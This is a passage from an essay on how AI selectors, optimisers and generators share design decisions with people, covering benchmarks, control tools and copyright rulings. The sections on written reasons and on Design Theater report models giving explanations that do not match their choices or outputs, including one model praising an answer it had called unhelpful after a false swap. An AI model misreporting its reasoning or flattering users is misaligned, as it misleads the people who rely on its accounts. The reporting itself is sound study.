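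They did not ask people to rate the objects, so even the jars may look luxurious only to the models. The six models only compare pictures with words and do not reason in text as Gemini does. Their disagreement is good evidence that a slider's effect depends on the model behind it, but weaker evidence about a selector that can reason in text about images.

*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models of that second kind against professional designers. Three designers rated each of 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour and layout. Ratings from the seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correlated with the designers' average ratings at 0.50 to 0.57.

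The designers did not agree closely with one another either. Their agreement was 0.368 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.637. That implies a reliability of about 0.37 for a single rating, so a fourth designer's ratings would correlate with the average of the other three at about √(0.37 × 0.637) = 0.49. By this rough estimate, a leading model predicts the panel's average at least as well as one more designer would. The comparison somewhat favors the models because each model rated every page, while different designers rated different pages. Differences in the designers' strictness therefore count as disagreement among them.

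The models were much less sensitive to particular faults. Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged 660 pages, for instance by spoiling the spacing or typography. Qwen3.8-Max gave the damaged version the same overall score as the original in 86.4% of cases, but when shown both versions together, it identified the damaged one about 80% of the time. An AI selector therefore seems to work better comparing designs than scoring them one by one, which supports Mutator's use of paired contests.

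### Images and captions in a closed loop

The loop can also run without a human or AI selector. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a captioning model. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, the captioning model described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at seven settings for caption randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

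One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Almost nothing of the original request was left in the final texts, whose average distance from the starting ones was about 0.85 to 0.87, close to the 0.90 that typically separated two of the varied starting prompts.

The final texts fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial rooms. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". The number 12 partly reflects the grouping method, which divides any collection into some number of groups. Runs with very different beginnings still produced similar pictures, which is stronger evidence of convergence. When the researchers tried 16 combinations of four generators and four captioning models, the pictures again converged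 on clusters of similar images. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, and the choice of generator only 0.2%.

Another study of such loops, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), found that successive images were generally very similar from the second round on. This shows that a loop settles quickly, but it doesn't show that different loops settle on the same thing.

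No model in Hintze and colleagues' loop compared or rejected anything, although they write that the systems judge their own creative outputs, so their result is about repeated copying. The models were fairly old, and the word limit forced each caption to leave out most of the picture. The researchers point out that people who pass a story along a chain also drift towards what is familiar to them. In Mutator, Gemini was given the word "chicken" in every contest, whereas each caption in the loop replaced the request before it. A person watching the loop could have noticed that the prime minister was gone and put him back.

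### Do the written reasons show why the model chose?

Gemini had to explain all 1,600 of its choices, and Banarse and colleagues regard the resulting "audit trail" as a major advantage and even as part of the artwork. They argue that Gemini chooses more reliably when it first lists each picture's good and bad features, because the choice then builds on the text it has just written.

That may be true of the lists. But in the researchers' template, Gemini gives the number of the winning image before it explains its reasoning, so the explanation cannot have guided that choice.

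Other experiments show that a model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), models answered true-or-false questions and explained their answers. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 33.2% of cases combined a right answer with a wrong explanation. Another AI model marked the explanations, so these figures are approximate.

Models can also justify choices they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 chose the better of two written answers, and the experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one. The model detected the swap in 99 of 100 cases. But in one example, where its first preference was weak, it accepted the swap and praised the answer it had just called unhelpful. A model choosing between two nearly identical chickens is also likely to have a weak preference.

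The test with damaged web pages is closer to design work. Claude Opus 5 did best at diagnosis, but it correctly identified the damaged page, the kinds of fault and all their locations in only 24.7% of cases. It nevertheless repaired 75.6% of the pages. Some models could apparently repair a page from its code alone. Qwen3.7-Plus repaired 34.2% of pages with screenshots and 33.2% without them. On pages that Qwen3.8-Max had diagnosed correctly, giving it the diagnosis still raised its repair rate by 24.2 percentage points. What a model writes can therefore influence what it does next without fully explaining it.

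A researcher could test the reasons Gemini gives in the same way. If Gemini writes that it chose a form for its red comb, the researcher can recolour the comb and repeat the contest. If Gemini chooses the same form again but now cites its posture, the comb was probably not the reason. Banarse and colleagues do not report such a test.

Gemini also summarised each generation from its own explanations, and then the whole run from those summaries. One summary from the chicken experiment describes generation 100 as an exploratory search for a basic body, but in the experiment's overall narrative, the exploratory phase ended at about generation 20. The two texts may come from different runs, but a reader who saw only the overall narrative would get a tidier account of the search.

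Having another AI model check the explanations may not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models on questions that required looking at an image. When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, the models accepted 36% to 39% of those they had called definitely incorrect without one.

The trail records which form won each contest, and the program saves the genotypes and pictures of every generation. Someone can use these records to find when a feature disappeared, whether or not Gemini's explanation for it was true.

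### The artist as system designer

Banarse and colleagues argue that the artist's role changes from gardener to "system designer". The artist writes the goal, chooses the starting form and the settings, and judges the final results, but no longer picks forms one at a time. In terms of the six jobs, the artist still sets the goal, defines the space and approves, but hands over selecting.

These are important jobs. The choice of starting form determined whether the result was clutter or a recognisable chicken, and the researchers made that choice after seeing earlier runs fail. They also argue that a person could not manage hundreds of generations by hand. That is true of one person in one sitting, but Picbreeder's users got further by building on one another's work.

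However, the artist supplies very little of the information in a run. Picking one noun from a list of 1,824 conveys at most about 11 bits, roughly as much as three clicks in Picbreeder, while Gemini's 1,600 choices convey up to 1,600 bits. The artist chooses the subject, such as a chicken, but Gemini's choices and the program's random mutations largely determine what it looks like.

The artist also loses the chance to change the goal. A run produces about 1,600 forms, and the artist need only look at the last 16. Gemini judges every form by its likeness to the target, so it would reject a form like the Picbreeder egg that began to look like a teapot. Banarse and colleagues describe the ammonite spirals as beautiful, but count them as a trap because they were not the target. An artist choosing the forms might have stopped there and kept one.

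An artist can still find the discarded forms in the records afterwards and could start a new run from a saved genotype. But few people will look through 1,600 pictures to see what they missed, and doing so would bring back much of the work the system was meant to save. An artist who only adjusts the prompt between runs makes one decision every three hours.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the artist take part in selection again. Gemini scored 25 forms at once for their likeness to a target, and the program bred from the top few, usually five. A generation took as little as 10 to 15 seconds, so an artist could watch, add to or overrule Gemini's choices, and change the prompt along the way.

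Gemini's scores were very unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, it might give scores of up to 500 in one call, then give almost everything 0 when called again with the same images and prompt. Breeding from the top five requires only the order of the scores, but there is hardly any order when nearly every form gets 0. The researchers were still impressed by some of the results, including a set of antlers that a person selected at the end. In this version, an artist who liked an ammonite could have kept it.

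## How much do prompts and edits let a person decide?

Mutator's artist gave Gemini one noun and waited about three hours, but most people who use an image generator write a sentence, wait a few seconds and then ask for changes. A sentence can request things that no sequence of clicks in the lamp tool could produce, such as a lamp with two shades. Yet the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users sufficient control over the result. The way a generator makes a picture explains much of that conclusion.

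### From noise to a picture

Many current generators use a method known as diffusion. Given the prompt "a lamp with two green shades", such a generator works roughly like this:

1. A language model may rewrite the prompt. ChatGPT, for example, expanded users' requests into longer prompts for the image model DALL·E 3.
2. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers.
3. The program fills a grid with random noise, which looks like television static. A number called the seed determines the noise.
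4. A neural network takes in the grid and the numbers from the prompt, and estimates which part of the grid is noise.
5. The program removes a little of that noise and returns to step 4, often 20 to 50 times. Broad shapes settle early and details late.
6. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Developers train the network by adding noise to captioned pictures and having it estimate the noise. It learns what usually appears with which words. When a prompt doesn't specify details such as the table, the wall or the time of day, the network fills them in with whatever was common in its training pictures or favoured by later tuning on popular taste.

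Many tools also strengthen the prompt's influence. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt, *c*, and one without it, *u*, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = *u* + *g*(*c* − *u*)

If *u* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3 at some point in the grid, a strength *g* of 1 gives 0.3 and a strength of 5 gives 0.7. Higher values of *g* usually produce pictures that match the words more closely but vary less.

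Even so, the picture may include things the user didn't ask for and leave out things they did. The U.S. Copyright Office adds that the same prompt can produce a different picture each time, and that even experts have a limited ability to predict what a particular model will do.

### Seven controls

The prompt is only one of the controls that generators offer.

| Control | What the person fixes | What the model still decides |
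|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The subject, the style and anything else the words name | Everything unnamed, and the exact look of what is named |
| Seed | The starting noise | What the noise turns into |
| Reference image | A style, subject or composition to follow | Which features to copy, and how closely |
| Mask | The area that may change | What appears in that area |
| Layout, such as a sketch or labelled boxes | Where things go | What they look like |
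| Variation | The picture to stay close to | Which details change |
| Conversational edit, such as "make the shades smaller" | One change, in words | How to make it, and whether anything else changes too |

Midjourney users can set an exact seed, such as 123, but they can't know beforehand how it will affect the image. Seeds are more useful for comparisons, because repeating a prompt with the same seed gives nearly identical images. Someone who keeps the seed and changes "green" to "brass" can see roughly what that word does.

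Masks and variations both start from an existing picture. With a mask, the program can restore the original outside the marked area after every step, so only that area changes. To make a variation, the program adds some noise to the finished picture and then removes it. A little noise changes the texture of a lampshade, while a lot may replace the lamp. A conversational edit is easier to ask for than either, but unless the tool also applies a mask, the user has to check whether the rest of the picture stayed the same.

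### Three hundred bits and eight million

If each word in a 20-word prompt could be any of 30,000 equally likely words, each carries log₂(30,000), or about 14.9 bits, and the whole prompt carries about 300 bits. A one-megabyte image file holds eight million bits, about 27,000 times as many. Real prompts carry less than 300 bits per 20 words because words are partly predictable from their neighbours.

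The person didn't specify the rest, and little of it comes from chance. A typical seed is a 32-bit number. If the same prompt and seed give nearly the same picture each time, together their roughly 332 bits are enough to reproduce it closely with a given model. Almost everything else comes from regularities the model learned in training.

These numbers overstate how much the person gives up, because most of the eight million bits record details like the grain of a wall, which few people want to decide. Bits also don't measure importance, since adding the word "night" to a prompt can alter nearly every pixel. They are more useful for comparing how much different actions can add.

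| Action | Bits added, at most |
|---|---|
| Replacing one word in a 20-word prompt | 19 |
| Picking one of four pictures | 2 |
| Picking the best of 600 separate attempts | 9 |
| Picking one of four pictures 600 times, each time building on the last pick | 1,200 |
| Marking a rectangle on a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 38 |
| Repainting a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in 16 colours | 40,000 |

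Selecting among generated pictures adds little information if every attempt starts afresh, however long the person keeps trying, but much more if each choice carries over into the next picture, as in Picbreeder. Painting by hand can add even more, although nobody chooses 10,000 pixels independently. A few minutes of painting may therefore put more of a person's decisions into a picture than an afternoon of pressing "generate again".

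### Training the style of screens nobody has seen

Retouching a picture affects only that picture. Some apps now generate their screens on demand, and users will see screens that no designer has checked. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe a plugin for the design program Figma that lets a designer adjust the generator itself:

1. From a few existing screens, a language model writes four versions of a style guide.
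2. The designer describes a new screen, and the generator makes eight candidates, two from each version.
3. The designer picks one and edits it until it fits the app.
4. The program keeps the style guide that produced the picked screen and adds the finished screen to its examples. It then writes four new versions of the guide, which interpret the designer's edits in different ways.
5. It also updates a scoring model, and the designer moves on to another screen.

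The scoring model turns each screen into a list of numbers meant to capture its style, and compares a new screen's numbers with the average for the approved screens. When the designer picks a candidate, the model can shift that average towards it and away from the rejected ones. Once the app is in use, the generator makes eight versions of a screen and shows the user the one with the highest score, without a designer taking part.

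Twelve people with interface-design experience tried the plugin on two apps each, making four screens per app. Their prompts averaged 44 words, over twice the length in the calculation above, and they still made about 28 edits to each screen. They then compared screens from the original generator and the one they had trained, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained version in 61.5% of 239 comparisons. Eight of the 12 favoured the trained version overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original.

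The starting version already had the app's existing screens and a generated style guide, so the gain came from the feedback. But half of the test descriptions repeated or resembled screens that participants had already designed, which may have helped the trained version. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the style guide, the examples and the scoring model separately.

Two participants who trained generators from the same learning app ended up with different styles. One generator tended towards a light theme with buttons in several columns, and the other towards a dark green header. This is only one pair, but results that differ depending on who trained the generator are better evidence of control than user satisfaction is.

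The plugin sometimes got designers' preferences wrong. One participant changed a button and saw the change reappear in later screens, but another kept making the same edits without effect. Several wanted to state a lasting rule in words. Some also picked screens for reasons other than style, such as choosing one with the wrong background colour because it would be quick to fix. By the final round, the scoring model ranked the picked screen above a rejected one only 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

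### Editing the steps before the result

GUIDE starts from finished screens, but designers often don't yet know what they want. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight designers for *DesignerlyLoop* and found that chat tools made it hard to change one assumption without accepting a whole chain of reasoning or starting again. Their tool lets designers edit the chain.

A DesignerlyLoop user sets out goals and constraints as connected boxes on a canvas. Each box opens a second canvas, where a language model proposes a series of steps for working on that part of the problem. In the researchers' example, a designer planning a storytelling app for children adds a box about onboarding for children who can't read, and the model suggests audio prompts and a guide character. The designer can rename, delete, reorder or regenerate any step, then send the results back to the main canvas. The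 designer can also include earlier boxes in a later request by connecting them to it.

Like Gemini's explanations in Mutator, the written steps may not describe how the model arrives at its suggestions. This matters less here, because the edited steps become part of the instructions for the model's next output.

Twenty professional designers each spent 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a simpler version, working on the same problem both times. Half used DesignerlyLoop first. Both versions had a canvas of connected boxes and used the same language model and prompts, but only DesignerlyLoop let designers rearrange the model's steps. The designers rated DesignerlyLoop's usability at 77.6 out of 100 and the simpler version's at 69 (p = 0.030). They also rated DesignerlyLoop as significantly more controllable (p = 0.002) and the designs they made with it as more novel and useful.

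Experts rated designs made with DesignerlyLoop higher for usefulness (p = 0.004) and overall quality (p = 0.006). Their ratings are stronger evidence than the participants' own, since participants could easily tell which tool was more elaborate. DesignerlyLoop gave participants more control but also took more mental effort to use. Wang and colleagues argue that this effort encouraged reflection and so improved the designs, but the study didn't vary effort separately from the tool. One participant thought the branching suited early exploration better than work that needs a quick answer.

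### When the explanation and the interface differ

A person can correct a design only if they know what is in it. Tools that generate interfaces from prompts often add an explanation of their design choices. A product manager without design training may accept this explanation as proof that the choices appear in the interface. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, July 2026) compared these explanations with the interfaces themselves.

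The researchers gave each of five tools the same 24 tasks, producing 120 interfaces. Eight tasks focused on organising information, eight on visual style and eight on how the interface should behave, such as letting a customer book a table. They used three measures.

The Thinking Fidelity Score measures how far each interface matches its explanation. Two evaluators listed every specific claim, such as a plan to use three columns, and checked it against the interface:

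score = (claims fully met + 0.5 × claims partly met) / all claims

With six of ten claims fully met, two partly met and two missing, the score is 0.7.

The Principle Adherence Score measures whether the interface meets needs that the prompt implies. The researchers built two design principles into each task without naming them, and the score is the share of them that the tool applied. For the tasks about behaviour, the principles included letting users undo mistakes and showing them what the system is doing.

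| Tool | Fidelity, all tasks | Fidelity, behaviour tasks | Principles, all tasks | Principles, behaviour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The average fidelity score was 0.75, and Imteyaz and colleagues summarise this as about a quarter of the stated reasoning not being fully implemented. The share of claims that fell short may be larger, because the same score could result from half of the claims being only partly met.

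Claude's results show why the researchers needed both scores. Its interfaces largely matched their explanations even in the behaviour tasks, but they met only one of the 16 principles there. A user who checked the explanation against the interface would find few discrepancies and still miss most of what was wrong. These faults are also hard to see, because a screenshot looks the same whether or not a booking form lets people correct an error.

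The third measure, the Design Homogeneity Index, compares the interfaces that different tools made for the same task. Each of its three parts is a distance between two interfaces, and a lower distance means they are more alike.

| What it compares | Most similar pair of tools | Least similar pair of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overall appearance | 0.119 | 0.151 |
| Colour | 20.6 | 39.7 |
| Layout | 0.181 | 0.211 |

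Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout and vary more in colour. The distances between pairs of tools fall in narrow ranges, but this shows only that every pair differed by a similar amount, which could still be large. Judging whether the average distance in appearance, 0.137, is small requires knowing how much human designers differ on the same tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no such comparison. They also barred all five tools from using outside code libraries, which may have made the interfaces more alike.

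The fidelity and principle scores don't depend on that comparison, but the study covered only one interface per tool and task. It also didn't test whether people notice the mismatches or would catch them by asking for changes.

### Copyright as an outside test

Tool makers and users have reasons to overstate how much the user decided. Copyright offices and courts have to decide whether a particular person controlled a particular picture enough to count as its author, and explain why.

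The U.S. Copyright Office judges prompts using older cases about who decided what, not by how imaginative the prompt is, because American copyright law requires very little creativity. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was an author because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and setting. When one person instructs another, their claim to authorship weakens as they leave more for the other to decide. In a later case, an organisation that commissioned a sculpture was not an author, even though it gave the sculptor detailed suggestions. But a man who had a printer compile maps was the author, because his directions were so specific that the printer only had to carry them out.

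By this reasoning, someone who writes a prompt is more like the organisation than the photographer. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office's explanation that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". Detailed prompts may describe what the user wants, but they do not currently control how the system carries it out. The Office limits this conclusion to current, generally available technology.

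According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a person can have copyright if their own work is perceptible in the output, or if they arrange or modify the output creatively. Someone who supplies their own drawing of a lamp as a reference image could therefore claim the parts of the drawing that remain visible in the output. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* mentions a comic book whose story and layout the Office protected, but not its AI-generated pictures. The author had arranged the pictures but, in the Office's view, had not decided what they showed.

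Chinese courts have more often treated a person's choices during generation as authorship. The artist Lin Chen spent a few hours generating a picture of a heart on Shanghai's Huangpu River in Midjourney, then used Photoshop to turn it into half a heart. CNA's *China’s courts grapple with copyright issues in the age of AI-generated art* reports that a court in Changshu protected the picture because Lin had controlled its colour, environment and light. The court found that a balloon company had infringed his copyright by using a similar picture in an online advertisement, and awarded him 10,000 yuan. But it did not protect the idea of half a heart on water, so the three-dimensional version that the company had installed on a lake did not infringe.

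In September 2026, a court in Wuhan announced a ruling on a 47-episode drama made mainly with AI tools. Its creators had written the script, chosen the source images, adjusted the prompts, thrown out clips that didn't meet their expectations and edited the rest. According to the National Law Review's *Wuhan Court Considers AI Token Costs in Calculating Damages for Copyright Infringement*, the court held that they had used aesthetic judgement and had substantive control over the final expression. It counted selecting and discarding material as part of that control, but only alongside much other work. The court also advised creators to keep their drafts and generation records, because a finished picture doesn't show who made which decisions.

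A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025, in a case about prompts rather than pictures. A company claimed copyright in six sets of prompts for Midjourney. One, 29 words long, asked for a jellyfish in the style of the artist Alphonse Mucha, on papyrus, with mirror symmetry. The National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) reports that the court considered the prompts unordered lists of common artistic terms that expressed only ideas. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, adds that the court found no aesthetic judgement or independent point of view in them. Mondaq's *Copyright In AI Prompts* notes that the court left open whether a more elaborate prompt could qualify for copyright.

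The Shanghai case also shows that a short prompt can have a large effect. Another account had entered the same prompts and got similar pictures, so the words fixed the general look. Anyone who typed them would have got that look, though, because most of it came from what Midjourney had learned about Mucha, papyrus and jellyfish.

### Six hundred prompts

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal over a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* notes that this leaves open how much a person must contribute for a work to be protected. It also reports that a Munich court denied protection to generic AI images that nobody had reworked, but accepted that substantial human input could change the result. The law firm Mayer Brown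 (2026) likewise finds no clear American rule on how much human contribution is enough.

Jason Allen's lawsuit may help settle how much prompts and edits let a person decide. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair, and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he refined the picture through more than 600 prompts and compares the software to a camera. The Office maintains that copyright covers only the elements a human created.

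The Decoder reports that the Office has compared prompting to throwing dice. The comparison fits a person who starts afresh 600 times and keeps the best result, since picking one picture from 600 adds only about nine bits of information. It fits much less well if the person keeps what works in each picture and changes the rest, because those decisions accumulate. The number of prompts doesn't show which method the person used.

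Allen's case was still pending in late November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reported that both sides had asked the court to rule without a trial. China's Supreme People's Court had issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (Zhao) reports that the judges disagreed so much about whether AI-generated content can have copyright that they left the question to future cases.

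## What do these loops do to designers and their designs?

Experimenters can give similar people different tools, compare the designs, and ask each person how much control they felt, whereas courts have to work out after the event how much a person controlled a picture. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment with a task that didn't involve taste, so they could measure how good the designs were.

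### Forty novices and a virtual hand

The task was to design a way of touching objects in virtual reality. If a virtual hand simply copies the real one, nothing beyond arm's length is within reach. In the technique the participants worked on, the virtual hand copies the real one up to a distance *D* from the shoulder and then stretches:

virtual reach = *r* + *k*(*r* − *D*)²

Here *r* is how far the real hand extends. A large *k* brings distant objects within reach, but a slight movement of the real hand can then carry the virtual hand past its target. Participants also set the strength and timing of a vibration that signalled a touch. A good design was fast and had little overshoot, which is how far the virtual hand went past the target.

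Chan and colleagues randomly divided 40 novice designers, mostly master's students, into two groups of 20. The designer-led group adjusted the four settings with sliders. They had up to an hour, and could try any design immediately or run a formal test of 36 reaches. In the other group, an optimiser chose the designs. It worked much like the preference-learning tools described earlier, but learned from measured times and errors instead of choices. It proposed 40 designs, the first ten at random, and the participant had to complete all 36 reaches with each. Everyone submitted three designs at the end.

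| | Designer-led | Optimiser-driven | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | < 0.05 |
| Average time per reach | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | Not significant |
| Different designs tried | 271 | 40 | – |
| Formal tests | 12.5 | 40 | – |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes | – |
| Creativity support, out of 100 | 75.3 | 65.4 | 0.011 |
| Expressiveness (part of creativity support) | 44.9 | 23.0 | 0.001 |
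| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | 0.011 |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | 0.040 |

The optimiser group's designs overshot by about a third less and were about as fast. Its members rated their agency and their ownership of the designs much lower (both p < 0.001), but were no less satisfied with the designs or confident in them. Most of the gap in creativity support comes from expressiveness. The index is the sum of six scores divided by three, so the 21.9-point gap in expressiveness lowers it by about seven points.

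Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, these differences must have come from the way of working or from chance. It is less clear which part of the process reduced the overshoot. The optimiser group spent 26 more minutes on the task and made 1,440 reaches in formal tests, compared with about 450 in the designer-led group. Participants also tested their own final designs, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the virtual hand. The designer-led group also practised while trying designs informally, but the study did not record how much.

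### More ground covered in fewer tries

Chan and colleagues also measured how widely each group searched. They split the range of each of the four settings in half, which divides the design space into 16 boxes, and counted the boxes in which each participant tried at least one design. The optimiser group covered around 1.5 times as many boxes, despite trying far fewer designs.

Chance explains some of this. Ten random designs fall into about 7.6 of the 16 boxes on average (16 × (1 − (15/16)¹⁰)), so the optimiser had probably covered nearly half of the space before it began to use what it had learned. A designer who started with ten random designs could get the same benefit without an optimiser.

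The researchers also measured the average distance between one design and the next, which was again larger in the optimiser group. They interpret short steps as design fixation, the tendency to stay with an early idea and neglect the alternatives. But taking short steps is also a sensible way to learn what a slider does. The interviews are better evidence of fixation, because six people in the designer-led group described something like it, such as spending most of their time on fine-tuning. One was dissatisfied but did not want to start again, because that would be "another long investment".

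The optimiser group had seen more of the design space, but they had not decided where to look and did not feel that they had explored more. They rated the tool's support for exploration at 49.3, against 53.5 in the designer-led group, a difference well within chance.

Several designers had ideas they could not pass on to the optimiser. One wanted the vibration to come closer to the moment of touch, but the optimiser never proposed it. Another had to make 36 reaches with obviously bad designs. Ten wanted an explanation, particularly when a new design was suddenly worse than the last. This happens when an optimiser tests a part of the design space where it has little data. Others enjoyed the surprise, at least for the first half of the session, and two said that the AI had taken the lead and should take the responsibility.

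Participants had little to decide in the final choice. They had to submit three designs from the optimiser's Pareto front, which contained 3.3 designs on average. If the front contained exactly three, they had to submit all of them, and if it contained fewer, they submitted the same design more than once. This stage took 2.2 minutes on average.

These participants were in the loop throughout by Baum and Laux's causal test, because the optimiser could not continue without their reaches. One felt some ownership for that reason, saying "the AI cannot go on designing without me working out those trials", but another said it "felt like working for the AI".

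### Steering the optimiser

Chan and colleagues concluded that such an optimiser suits novices when agency is not critical, and suggested letting designers give it partial ideas. Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization*, built a version that lets designers mark settings it must not try. They report that designers explored more widely with this version than without an optimiser. The designs were about as good as those from an optimiser without the designer's input, and the process was more efficient and much more engaging.

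To mark settings as forbidden, designers need some idea of which ones are bad. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) let designers describe what they want in writing instead. In each round, the optimiser produces eight candidates. A language model reads the designer's request, the earlier results and the predictions for all eight, then picks one and explains the choice. The designer can accept that candidate, adjust it with sliders or write another request.

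A request of any length can only influence which of eight candidates comes next, so it adds at most three bits of information per round. This helps explain why participants complained about precise requests, such as a score of at least 80 on one measure, which often failed because none of the eight candidates met them. People learned to ask for results and leave the settings to the program. Of 187 requests in the two studies, 170 named a result and 31 named a setting.

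In the first study, 18 people with a background in interface design or software each used three versions of the tool, in varied order. They adjusted five settings of a web page, such as text size, to improve two measures, such as speed and accuracy.

| | By hand | Optimiser with written requests | Optimiser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Quality of the designs | Lowest | In between | Highest |
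| People who preferred it | 3 | 12 | 3 |

The optimiser alone produced significantly better designs than either alternative. The version with requests did better than working by hand, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.071). Agency scores for the version with requests were significantly higher than for the optimiser alone and no different from those for working by hand. Adding requests therefore restored the sense of control but lowered the quality of the designs somewhat. Niwa and colleagues suggest that quality fell because the language model picks the candidate that fits the request, which may not be the one the optimiser ranks as most promising.

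That drawback might be smaller in real work, because the study used a formula to produce the speed and accuracy scores instead of testing the pages on real users. The scores fell as each setting moved away from a hidden ideal value. Smooth functions like this suit optimisers, but a designer's knowledge of what makes a page readable could help only where it matched the formula.

The second study compared written requests with forbidden settings, using 12 new participants. The designs were about equally good. Requests took significantly less mental effort, but forbidden settings gave people a stronger sense of agency (p = 0.032). Participants could see on the screen which settings they had ruled out, whereas with requests they had to trust that the program had followed them. One estimated that it had followed about half of theirs. Yet eight of the 12 preferred written requests, so people do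 not necessarily prefer the version that gives them the most control.

Niwa and colleagues expected the written explanations to increase trust, but found no significant difference. Some participants found the explanations useful. One had told the program to ignore advertising revenue, learned from an explanation that it was adding advertisements anyway, and then discovered that this hurt user ratings less than expected.

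### Opening a gallery of cars

An optimiser that dictates each design is an extreme case. People using the car-design tool of Walton and colleagues could ignore its suggestions completely, and in half of the 808 online sessions they did so and only watched. In another 36% they contributed only cars they had made in the editor, and in the remaining 14% they also selected cars from a gallery.

The tool had four galleries of cars it had already tested. Three used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best design of each kind, and sorted the cars by wheel speed, wheel size or body shape. The fourth showed cars picked at random. The table gives the averages from the published paper, *From Metrics to Meaning* by Walton, Evans and colleagues. The table's last two rows appear to cover only the sessions in which people gave some input.

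| Sessions | Average length | Improvement over the best starting car |
|---|---|---|
| No input | 7 minutes | 124% |
| Input from the editor only | 12 minutes | 243% |
| Input from at least one gallery | 28 minutes | 420% |
| Did not open a gallery | 9 minutes | 197% |
| Opened at least one gallery | 23 minutes | 373% |

People who opened a gallery stayed more than twice as long and ended with better cars. The galleries may have caused both differences, but three other explanations also fit the figures.

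The first explanation is that keen people both open galleries and stay longer. The second is that longer sessions give people more time to come across a gallery, so long sessions lead to gallery visits rather than the reverse. The third is that the program keeps breeding and testing cars while the session is open, so a person who opens a gallery and then steps away will still return to a better car.

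A rough calculation supports the third explanation. Dividing the average improvement by the average time spent gives about 17 percentage points per minute for people who opened a gallery and 21 for those who did not. Cars get harder to improve as they get better, so the lower rate does not mean that the galleries slowed anyone down. But there is no sign here of an advantage beyond the extra time.

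The percentages also need careful reading because they depend on the starting score. A car whose range rises from 3 to 303 has improved by 10,000%, while one that rises from 300 to 600 has improved by only 100%, although both gained the same distance. The starting cars in the study scored from 2.95 to 467. The groups' starting scores did not differ significantly, and the researchers compared the groups using ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values on the comparison but not on the averages in the table.

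Walton and colleagues then ran a laboratory study that removed some of these problems. Twelve engineering students started from the same cars and worked for exactly 40 generations, with one MAP-Elites gallery and one random gallery. With the length fixed, the researchers found no significant correlation between gallery use and improvement, and they accept that longer sessions may explain the online result. But with only 12 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Everyone also had both galleries, so neither study compared people who were given suggestions with people who were not.

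The students' selections did not match their stated preferences. All nine who selected gallery cars took more from the MAP-Elites gallery than from the random one. But when asked to compare the galleries, four students mostly favoured MAP-Elites, five favoured the random gallery and three were divided. Three of the five who favoured the random gallery had selected more cars from the MAP-Elites gallery.

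The study also shows why clicks are an incomplete record of influence. One student never selected a gallery car, so a click log would show no influence, but they said that the galleries offered variations on designs they were already copying. Another used the galleries for comparison once their own edits had stopped helping. A third deliberately picked poor cars to get new ideas, but in a click log those choices would look like preferences.

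### One dataset, three accounts

The online results are the same in the 2024 preprint and the published paper, but the emphasis differs. In the preprint, Walton and colleagues wrote that neither study gave convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than random ones. They drew no conclusion from the fact that people selected more cars from the MAP-Elites galleries, because the galleries had offered different numbers of distinct cars. They also found no significant difference in improvement between people who used the galleries' cars and people who used only the editor.

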